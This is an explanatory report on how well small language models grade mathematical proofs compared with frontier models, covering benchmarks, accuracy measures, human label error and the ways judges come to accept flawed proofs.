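# Small language models as judges of mathematical proofs: their errors, their biases and the effect on benchmark rankings

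## Grading proofs with language models

A large language model is an AI system that produces text, and the strongest can now write full proofs for very hard mathematical problems. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. They give the problems to many models, grade the answers and rank the models by score. When the problems ask for proofs, a grader has to read each proof and decide whether it is correct. Increasingly, the grader is another language model, called the judge. The model that wrote the proof is called the generator.

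A benchmark with 200 problems, ten generators and four attempts at each problem produces 8,000 proofs. Human experts could grade them, but slowly. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 graders needed four weeks for about 5,000 proofs. All of them were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it. Each new generator adds more proofs to grade. A frontier judge, one of the strongest and most expensive models on the market, works in hours. A small judge costs less. It is a model that is low-priced or has downloadable ("open") weights, with between 8 billion and a few hundred billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In May 2026, Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid about 16 cents a proof for the frontier model Claude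 Opus 4.7 and about a sixth of a cent for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. At those prices, grading the 8,000 proofs would cost roughly $1,300 with Claude Opus 4.7 or $13 with GPT-OSS-120B.

The saving from using a small judge is useful only if its verdicts are accurate and its errors don't favor some generators over others. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) rejects small judges as both inaccurate and biased. Other 2026 studies found them as good as frontier judges, or nearly so. The studies gave their judges different tasks and counted mistakes differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

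### Why a proof needs a reader

Checking short answers is nearly a solved problem. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a language model compared final answers with the known answers and agreed with human graders on 98.9% of 800 answers. Its main task was to recognise the same answer in a different notation.

A proof has no comparable answer to match against, since the whole argument must be graded. In the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, contestants are given positive integers k and d and must prove that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n exceed d. A reference solution is of limited help because a correct proof may take a quite different route.

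Some proof problems end in a number, but a correct number is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is valid. Dekoninck and colleagues took solutions with correct final answers and had experts check the reasoning. For OpenAI's model o3, only 59.5% of the correct answers came with a valid proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same final-answer accuracy and lost only 8% of that accuracy when the proof also had to be valid. A benchmark that checked only final answers would have scored the two models about equally. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual faults: models assume what they are supposed to prove, generalise from a few small cases, add a convenient hypothesis, or cite a plausible but false theorem.

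Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only if it is written in a formal language. The proofs in these benchmarks are in ordinary mathematical prose, so someone would have to translate each one first, and the translation would have to preserve any mistakes along with the argument.

### What the judge reads and returns

Every judge reads the problem and the candidate proof. In the simplest version of the task, it reads nothing else and answers "correct" or "incorrect". Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) chose this version in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* because a mathematician exploring a new question has no reference solution to consult. A benchmark maker usually has one and can give the judge that solution, a marking scheme or both.

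A marking scheme divides a problem's points among the steps of its solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes one for a USAMO problem that asks for a proof that a polynomial has a non-real root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument that finds two related polynomials with a zero coefficient in the same position, two for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and two for proving that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct. If this last proof is flawed, the total cannot exceed five. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the paper's schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The human graders used the schemes as guides and gave credit for valid alternative solutions.

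Many studies ask the judge for a score from 0 to 7, the scale used for each problem at the IMO. Luong and colleagues reduce the scale to four grades: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for none. Grayzel's judges could return only those four scores, so a judge that would otherwise give a proof 4 had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 is a pass. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three of Grayzel's small judges passed, human graders had given 32 a score of 4 or 5.

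The pass mark varies between studies. Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as correct, while Grayzel accepts a 6, so a proof with one small slip is flawed in one study and correct in the other. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, use the kind of error instead. Their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. The model judges must also explain their verdict and locate the error. This test is stricter because a judge can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. When the explanation also had to be sound, the share of flawed proofs that judges handled correctly fell by 12.3 percentage points on average.

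| Study | What the judge reads besides problem and proof | What the judge returns | Which proofs count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Nothing; a reference solution in one experiment | Correct or incorrect | Those the human grader labelled correct |
| Ma and colleagues | Reference solution, marking scheme, both or neither | A score from 0 to 7 | No pass mark; the study compares scores |
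| Naik and colleagues | Nothing | Correct or incorrect | Human score of 7 |
| Grayzel | Reference solution | 0, 1, 6 or 7 | Human score of 6 or 7 |
| Kong and colleagues | Nothing | Verdict, reasons and place of the error | Those without a fatal error |

A judge can also compare several proofs of one problem and pick the best, as Mahdavi and colleagues' judge did in some experiments. This helps in choosing which of a generator's attempts to submit, but benchmark makers can't use it to determine whether the chosen proof is correct.

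### Three human-graded collections

Researchers need proofs that people have already graded to test a judge, and most work on small judges uses three collections of them. The Open Proof Corpus, from Dekoninck and colleagues, contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. Six models wrote the proofs, and human graders marked 43% of them correct and the rest incorrect.

IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems. Each solution has a human score from 0 to 7. Roughly equal numbers are good, nearly good, poor and worthless, a mix that a single generator probably wouldn't produce.

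ProofBench, from Ma and colleagues, has 435 proofs graded on the same scale. Three generators (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each tried the same 145 problems, which makes the dataset convenient for testing whether a judge treats generators alike.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge grades 100 proofs, of which human experts consider 30 correct and 70 flawed. The figures here are invented.

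| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Flawed proofs | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The judge accepts 27 of the 30 correct proofs, so its correct-proof acceptance rate is 90%. It accepts 21 of the 70 flawed proofs and rejects the other 49, so its flawed-proof acceptance rate is 30%. The judge and the humans give the same verdict on 27 + 49 = 76 of the 100 proofs, so pass agreement is 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct proofs (90%) and on flawed ones (70%), or 80%.

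The invented judge's agreement of 76% is only six points higher than a judge would score on the same set by failing every proof without reading it. Of the 48 proofs that the invented judge passed, 21 are flawed. The same problem occurs with real data. In Grayzel's sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, just under 30% were correct, and failing every proof gave a pass agreement of 0.715. Doing the same gives 0.659 on the full 1,000 proofs and 0.784 on ProofBench. An agreement of 0.80 would therefore be a fair result on the full IMO-GradingBench but barely better than failing every proof on ProofBench.

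Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected if each grader kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here the humans pass 30% of proofs and the judge passes 48%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.52 = 0.508. Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.76 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or about 0.51. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

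Kappa still depends somewhat on the mix of proofs. If 70 of the 100 proofs were correct and the judge kept the same two acceptance rates, pass agreement would rise to 84% and kappa to 0.61, though the judge would be no better. Balanced accuracy would stay at 80%, so it is the safer figure to apply to another collection, provided the flaws in both collections are about equally hard to find.

None of these measures shows how a judge reached its verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that passes a proof only if its text contains a row of three hyphens and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. On the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, the rule was right 65% of the time, ahead of two of the language models they compared it with. About 64% of those proofs are flawed, however, so failing them all would do nearly as well. Their other result is harder to dismiss, because a very simple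 classifier, working from a numerical summary of each text, reached 75%. Some of the models that generated the proofs are right more often than others and have recognisable habits of layout (OpenAI's reasoning models often use those hyphens), so a judge can score well by recognising which model wrote a proof.

Overall rates also don't show which generators benefit from the errors. Suppose the 70 flawed proofs in the table came from two generators, 35 from each. If the judge wrongly passed 10 from one and 11 from the other, it would be lenient, scoring both too high. If it passed 3 and 18, it would show favouritism, because one generator would gain far more than the other. Every number computed above would be the same in both cases, so researchers can detect favouritism only by calculating acceptance rates separately for each generator.

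Self-consistency measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same proof again. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof and counted the proofs on which all three verdicts matched. The verdicts are less likely to all match when there are more runs, so figures from different numbers of runs are not comparable. A high figure also does not imply accuracy, since a judge that fails every proof is perfectly self-consistent.

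For scores from 0 to 7, Ma and colleagues report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the human score, and the bias, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. A positive bias means the judge scores too high on average.

Papers on proof grading use "false negative" for opposite mistakes, so false-negative rates from two papers may not be comparable. Naik and colleagues use the term for a flawed proof that the judge accepts, because the judge failed to detect an error. Kong and colleagues use it for a correct proof that the judge rejects. Grayzel calls an accepted flawed proof a "false positive", because the judge wrongly declared the proof correct, and most papers follow that usage. The term "flawed-proof acceptance rate" avoids the ambiguity.

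### How far to trust the human labels

All these measures treat the human grade as the truth, and human graders make mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues gave about a tenth of their proofs to a second grader, and the two graders agreed on 90.4% of them. From this they estimated how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader errs with probability p, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

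0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

The solution is p ≈ 0.05, or about one label in twenty.

The formula assumes that the two graders err independently, which is doubtful. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and an error that one expert misses is more likely than average to be missed by another. When both miss it, they agree, which lowers the formula's estimate of the error rate. For much of the project, both graders also saw a summary of possible problems in each proof, written by the model o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found no sign that the summaries biased graders towards o4-mini's verdicts, but they could still have led both graders to look for problems in the same places. The true error rate is probably somewhat above 5%.

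Label errors limit the accuracy that a judge can appear to achieve. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score about 95%, and a judge as accurate as one human grader would score about 90%. The 90.4% figure is the rate at which two graders agree, but Mahdavi and colleagues read it as the graders' accuracy and concluded that the collection could not separate strong judges. There is more headroom than they allowed, but only about five percentage points, or about 15 of the 292 test proofs.

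Human graders have more room to disagree when the scale is finer or the mathematics is harder. In ProofBench, 41% of the solutions had more than one grader, and those graders came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark in graph theory, compared two experts' grades on graduate-level proofs and found a kappa of 0.57 on one set of proofs and 0.52 on another. A language-model judge agreed with the individual experts about as well, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.64. When experts disagree this much, a judge can hardly be expected to match their grades more closely.

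Some studies therefore settle disagreements between experts before they test any judge. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts separately graded 48 solutions using the marking scheme and a reference solution, then discussed their differences and agreed on a single grade for each solution. This discussion catches flaws that only one expert noticed, but if both missed a flaw, the agreed grade doesn't reflect it, and a judge that correctly marks the solution down is scored as wrong.

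## How accurate small judges are compared with frontier judges

Small judges are usually about 7 to 13 percentage points less accurate than frontier judges on olympiad proofs when neither sees a reference solution, mostly because they accept flawed proofs more often. The judges rank differently on university-level proofs, where some frontier models do no better than small ones.

### The main comparison

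In April 2026, Naik and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of small and frontier judges. Their small judges were two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and two from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, where the number before the "B" is the parameter count in billions. The frontier judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena, a third set of human-graded olympiad proofs. Each judge graded the proofs three times with each of three prompts.

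Averaged over datasets and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning. The small judges were worse mainly at noticing flaws. On average, they passed flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier judges did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, so these figures imply an average gap of six or seven points between the groups, compared with 11 points between the best and worst judges.

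The choice of prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One of the three prompts, GIMO, demands a strict check of every step. It brought the flawed-proof acceptance rate close to zero for most judges, but it also made them reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy with it, which left it at 72.7% at most, below the average of the weakest small judge. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to a model used with a particular prompt. Naik and colleagues later closed much of the gap by combining several specialised prompts.

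Small judges trailed frontier judges by up to about 25 points in self-consistency, a larger gap than in accuracy. Even the most consistent small judge, Qwen3.5-122B, was 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier judge. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times on only 76.8% of the proofs, so nearly a quarter of them could pass or fail depending on the run. This is a serious problem for checking a single proof. It matters less for a benchmark score, because random changes of verdict, unlike leniency, partly cancel out over hundreds of proofs.

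These results use the strict pass mark of 7 on IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench, while ProofArena labels proofs only as correct or incorrect. When Naik and colleagues also counted a 6 as a pass on IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy and self-consistency changed for most models. Presumably, some of the "flawed" proofs that small judges accept are nearly correct. The strict pass mark is reasonable for research mathematics, but accepting such proofs would not count as a mistake on a benchmark that awards them 6 points.

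### Wrong verdicts per thousand proofs

The practical effect of an 11-point gap in balanced accuracy depends on how many of the proofs are correct. Suppose, for simplicity, that a frontier judge with Gemini's balanced accuracy of 87.7% errs on 12.3% of correct proofs and 12.3% of flawed ones. Its two error rates add up to 24.6%, while those of a small judge at 76.6% add up to 46.8%, or 22.2 points more. If the extra points split between passing flawed proofs and rejecting correct ones in the 13.3 to 1.1 ratio that Naik and colleagues found, the small judge passes 32.8% of flawed proofs and rejects 14.0% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 proofs.

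| | 30% correct, frontier judge | 30% correct, small judge | 5% correct, frontier judge | 5% correct, small judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs passed | 86 | 230 | 117 | 312 |
| Correct proofs rejected | 37 | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| Total wrong verdicts | 123 | 272 | 123 | 319 |
| Total proofs passed | 349 | 488 | 161 | 355 |

Per 1,000 proofs, the small judge makes about 150 more mistakes than the frontier judge when 30% of the proofs are correct, and nearly 200 more when 5% are. A generator that proves 5% of its theorems would score about 16% with the frontier judge and 36% with the small one, and nearly nine in ten of the proofs that the small judge passed would be flawed. Neither judge is good enough for a benchmark this hard, because failing every proof would produce only 50 wrong verdicts, fewer than either judge makes, though it would also give every generator a score of zero.

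The calculation assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same as the proofs change, but they may not. A weak generator may make cruder mistakes that any judge can see, in which case the figures for 5% are too pessimistic.

### The gap in 2025

A year earlier, Dekoninck and colleagues compared judges on the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, again without a reference solution. They reported plain accuracy, and a judge that marked every proof as incorrect would score 64%.

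| Judge | Cost for the test set | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $117.77 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | $104.42 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $135.47 | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | $29.57 | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | $3.79 | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $27.70 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | not given | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $28.21 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
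| Qwen3-8B | not given | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | $20.33 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Qwen3-235B was 7.5 points less accurate than GPT-5 and cost about 1/31 as much. With only 292 proofs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly four or five points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B was clearly worse, no more accurate than a judge that fails every proof. Voting over five runs didn't help, because it removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

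At that time, a cheap judge that worked had 235 billion parameters. By 2026 much smaller models were usable. Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, well above the 50% that a judge would get by always giving the same verdict. Newer models also did better than older ones of about the same size. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, where the judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the human grades was 0.08, where 1 is perfect, and its successor Qwen3.5-9B's was 0.31. Both figures are low, but the newer model's grades at least partly reflect the quality of the proof.

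Frontier judges improved too, so the gap didn't close. It was 7.5 points between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 in 2025, and averaged six or seven points between Naik and colleagues' two groups of judges in 2026. The datasets and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a much smaller model now seems to come about as close to the frontier as Qwen3-235B did in 2025.

### Size and reasoning effort

Above the smallest sizes, parameter count is a poor predictor of accuracy. The weakest judge in Naik and colleagues' comparison was Qwen3.5-35B, which did worse than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. In the 2025 table, GPT-4.1 came last despite costing five times as much to run as Qwen3-235B. The models at the top of that table all reason before answering, while GPT-4.1 is a general-purpose model that answers without reasoning at length. R1-Qwen3-8B scored six points higher than Qwen3-8B, which is the same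 size. Its developer, DeepSeek, had trained R1-Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by the much larger R1.

In one test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, judges scored 48 solutions to USAMO problems from 0 to 7 with no reference or marking scheme. The test measured their agreement with experts by weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. Giving a 7 where the experts gave a 1 therefore carries a penalty 36 times as large as giving a 7 where they gave a 6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a weighted kappa of 0.40 with reasoning on and 0.07 with it off.

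In the same test, a small judge matched the frontier:

| Grader | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two human experts, compared with each other | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 |

These results suggest that a model with 27 billion parameters can grade about as well as GPT-5, but 48 solutions to six problems are too few to establish this, and the scores of several judges changed by 0.05 or more between runs. Experts had also inserted the flaws into correct solutions, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, points out that inserted errors can be unlike those that arise in practice. It is safer to conclude that every judge scored far below the human experts.

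More reasoning also helps the small judges that Naik and colleagues studied. Their main comparison ran frontier models at high reasoning effort and small models at lower effort. When they raised the small judges' effort on a subset of 400 proofs, both balanced accuracy and self-consistency improved. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from how long the models reasoned, and a user can narrow the gap somewhat without paying for a frontier model.

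Frontier judges seem to stop improving at higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its low setting, had the highest balanced accuracy in the comparison. Kong and colleagues found almost identical judging error rates for GPT-5.5 at its two highest settings, even though the higher one raised the model's success rate at proving undergraduate theorems from 53.3% to 64.5%.

### Beyond olympiad problems

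In the available tests, small judges mostly fall no further behind frontier judges on university mathematics than on olympiad problems, because the frontier judges are less accurate on university mathematics. This is so even though university mathematics relies on more definitions and theorems and its proofs can leave more to the reader, while olympiad problems need little background knowledge and models have seen a great many of them.

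In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that two smaller judges matched or slightly beat two frontier judges on 560 proofs of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The accuracy of o4-mini was 83.8%, against 83.6% for GPT-5, and that of R1-Qwen3-8B was 72.1%, against 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mix of proofs also differed from that for the IMO shortlist. The best generator solved more than 80% of the Putnam problems but 18% of the shortlist problems, so a judge that was too strict would lose much more accuracy on the Putnam set.

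*FaithSieve* (2026) compares small and frontier judges on proofs of 350 olympiad problems and 200 university problems. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote all the proofs, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. The judge had to call the proof correct or identify the first wrong step. On the olympiad proofs, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right overall verdict 76.0% of the time, well behind GPT-5.4 (88.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (89.1%). On the university proofs, Qwen scored 76.5%, while Opus fell to 77.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.5%. Only GPT-5.4, at 87.0%, was clearly more accurate than Qwen on these proofs.

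When the small judge had to find the error, its accuracy dropped to 53.7% on the olympiad proofs and 61.0% on the university ones, compared with 72.3% and 75.0% for GPT-5.4. Some of its correct rejections were therefore for the wrong reason. The test may also be too easy to show much about current benchmarks, since GPT-4o's mistakes are probably more obvious than those of the generators people want to rank now.

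Kong and colleagues' collection is harder, with 888 proofs of problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. The table shows how often each judge passed the correct proofs and the flawed ones. The balanced accuracy figures are this report's own calculations from the published rates.

| Judge | Weights | Correct proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
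| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Closed | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 82.5% | 33.1% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 91.5% | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94.0% | 51.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 96.4% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 95.2% | 61.3% | 67.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | Open | 95.2% | 61.3% | 67.0% |
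| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 66.9% | 35.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B is nine points behind the best judge, about the same gap as on olympiad proofs. But it matches Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most expensive models in the table, and the two make nearly the same errors, each passing more than 60% of the flawed proofs. It also matches GPT-5.2, which makes the opposite error, rejecting a third of the correct proofs. At this level a high price doesn't guarantee a good judge, and several open models beat most of the closed ones.

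Kong and colleagues chose their proofs in a way that makes the absolute rates look worse than they would on ordinary output. They ran Intern-S2-Preview-35B several times on each candidate proof and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This removed the proofs that are easy for a small judge and puts Intern-S2 at a particular disadvantage. The 61% acceptance rate is best read as a figure for plausible, difficult cases.

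On 91 of the doctoral-level proofs, requiring a sound explanation as well as the right verdict reversed part of the ranking. GPT-5.5 got credit on 53% of the correct proofs and 64% of the flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. GPT-OSS-120B had a balanced accuracy of 64%, because it passed nearly all the correct proofs, though it got credit on only a third of the flawed ones. Ninety-one proofs are too few to settle which model is better, but there is good evidence that GPT-5.5 lost credit by being too strict. Kong and colleagues examined 95 correct proofs that it had rejected across the full collection and attributed 94 of the rejections to this, for instance when it treated a conventional omission as a real gap.

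Kong and colleagues compared how well each model judged the same 91 proofs with how well it proved the theorems itself. Success at proving had a rank correlation of 0.78 with handling flawed proofs correctly but only 0.21 with the overall judging score, which combines performance on correct and flawed proofs. Models that are better at proving theorems tend to catch more errors, but some of them also object to proofs that experts accept. This fits the olympiad results, where the small judges' weakness was almost entirely in catching errors.

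There is little evidence on research-level proofs, and most of it covers only frontier judges. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs pass it. One of its authors checked ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if a quarter of the accepted proofs were flawed, a random sample of ten would contain no flawed ones about 6% of the time. The check also doesn't measure how often the judge rejects correct proofs.

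*SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer frontier model from the second half of 2026, on proofs from papers that their authors had withdrawn from a machine learning conference. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described 13 others as correct. The model scored how severe the problems in each proof were. A randomly chosen flawed proof got a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even a frontier judge often failed to separate the two groups.

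A cheap model can judge research-level proofs well when it is given the published proof for comparison. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) reports over 90% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Flash in this setting. Without a reference, the size of the gap between small and frontier judges in research mathematics is still unknown, because neither *TCSAlgBench* nor *SnapJudge* reports results for both on the same proofs.

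## How small judges come to accept flawed proofs

When a small judge passes a flawed proof, it has often discussed the faulty step in its written assessment and approved it. Naik and colleagues read such assessments and found two recurring patterns: the judge repeats the invalid reasoning as if it were sound, or it supplies an argument missing from the proof and gives the proof credit for it.

### Repeating the error or repairing it

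Both patterns can occur with a very short proof. Here is an invented one that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive integers.
2. At least one of the three is even, so the product is divisible by 2.
3. The sum of the three is 3n, which is divisible by 3, so the product is divisible by 3.
4. A number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

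Step 3 is invalid. The integers 1, 4 and 7 add up to 12, which is divisible by 3, but their product is 28, which isn't. The error is easy to miss because the theorem and every separate claim in the proof are true, and only the inference marked by "so" in step 3 is wrong.

A judge that repeats the error would write that the sum is 3n, which is a multiple of 3, so the product is also a multiple of 3. This paraphrases the step without testing it. A judge that repairs the error would write that the product is divisible by 3 because one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. That argument is valid, but it isn't in the proof. Both judges would accept the proof. To catch the error, a judge has to test with some numbers whether a sum divisible by 3 guarantees a product divisible by 3.

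Naik and colleagues describe cases from GPT-OSS-120B's grading of olympiad proofs. One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and the judge reproduced the combination and accepted it. Another proof left its case analysis incomplete, and the judge invented the missing justification. They report that both patterns are common in all the models they studied, but they don't count how often each occurs. Olympiad problems may encourage judges to repair proofs, because the statement to be proved is almost always true and a capable judge can often find a valid reason for it.

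Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found the first pattern in much easier mathematics. A solution to a word problem about bandages simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B restated the calculation and accepted it without redoing the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's verdict was already partly determined before it wrote its check of the step. To test this, they changed the model's internal activations at the paragraph break just before the check, using a fixed vector computed from the difference between runs that caught an error and runs that missed one.

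With the vector added, the model gave the correct x + 59 and rejected the step. Across a set of competition-style problems, the best setting cut the number of flawed solutions the model accepted by a third. The written check therefore partly justifies a verdict the model was already likely to give. This may not be the whole explanation, since two thirds of the mistakes remained and the model ran without its longer reasoning mode.

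Formal checking avoids silent repairs, because a solver can't add a premise that the author forgot. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate each step of a logical derivation into formal notation, then a solver to check that the cited premises implied the step. This method agreed with human experts on 95.2% of derivations. Gemini 3 Pro, judging the derivations directly with a reference for comparison, agreed on 83.9%. Some of that gap must come from mistakes other than silent repairs, and the derivations were for logic puzzles, which are far easier to translate than olympiad proofs.

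### Which errors get through

Kong and colleagues classified the errors in flawed university-level proofs accepted by two judges, the frontier model GPT-5.5 and the small model Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

| Error that the judge missed | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 (46%) | 100 (40%) |
| Incomplete argument, such as a missing case | 14 (13%) | 45 (18%) |
| Wrong calculation | 15 (13%) | 32 (13%) |
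| Misread problem | 11 (10%) | 33 (13%) |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 (10%) | 14 (6%) |
| False mathematical statement | 5 (4%) | 14 (6%) |
| Other | 5 (4%) | 13 (5%) |
| All flawed proofs passed | 112 | 251 |

Leaps and incomplete arguments, which omit something a judge could supply, make up 58% of the total for both models. Wrong calculations and false statements, which a judge could repeat, make up 18% for both. The small judge passed more than twice as many flawed proofs, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. The selection of proofs put Intern-S2 at a disadvantage, which exaggerates the difference in number. Leaps may be the most common error in the collection, so the table doesn't show that they are harder to catch than other errors.

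One proof in the collection makes a leap that looks natural. It is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that any curve of minimum perimeter must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the minimum. It never shows that a minimum exists. Experts marked this as a fatal error, but the conclusion is correct, so it gives a judge familiar with the theorem little sign of a mistake.

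### Strict prompts reject correct proofs too

Telling the judge to be stricter, an obvious remedy, can make it less accurate. Naik and colleagues found that the GIMO prompt, which does this, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at high reasoning effort. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so if GPT-5.2 caught at least as many flaws with GIMO as before, its acceptance of correct proofs must have fallen by at least about 55 points.

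Checking one step at a time may make a judge miss the structure of the whole argument. For example, a proof might state early on that it is enough to consider even n, but explain why only at the end. A judge that requires every step to be justified immediately will reject it.

Smaller models show the same trade-off. Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to be more critical on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent competition problems. The share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error rose from 12.8% to 18.0%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 94.0% to 78.6%, a change about three times as large in percentage points.

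Strictness also doesn't guarantee that the judge finds the real error. In one prompt, Naik and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B to assume that a proof was incorrect unless every step convinced it otherwise. The model then identified the actual error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Two less extreme prompts, one asking for strict grading and the other for a search for false lemmas, gave different results on 51% of the problems.

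Small changes to a prompt's wording can also affect accuracy, at least for weaker judges. Mahdavi and colleagues tested five prompts that included no marking scheme. One judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 47 to 58 depending on the prompt, while a more accurate judge's score stayed between 74 and 75. A benchmark's scores may therefore change when its judge's prompt changes, even if the judge and the proofs stay the same.

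### Borderline proofs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same proof. Zhou and colleagues collected flawed solutions that a judge passed at least once in 16 runs, even though it correctly located the error in at least one other run.

A judge's verdict on a proof near its borderline is close to a coin toss. If a judge passes a proof half the time, three runs will give differing verdicts 75% of the time. Qwen3.5-35B's three verdicts differed on 23.2% of the proofs in ProofBench. If every proof either always got the same verdict or had a 50% chance of passing, about 31% of the proofs would be in the second group. Some proofs fall between these extremes, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how many verdicts could depend on chance.

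A majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's verdict more consistent, but it improves accuracy only when the judge gets the proof right in more than half of its runs. If a judge passes a particular flawed proof in 60% of runs, a majority of five runs will pass it 68% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of runs grows.

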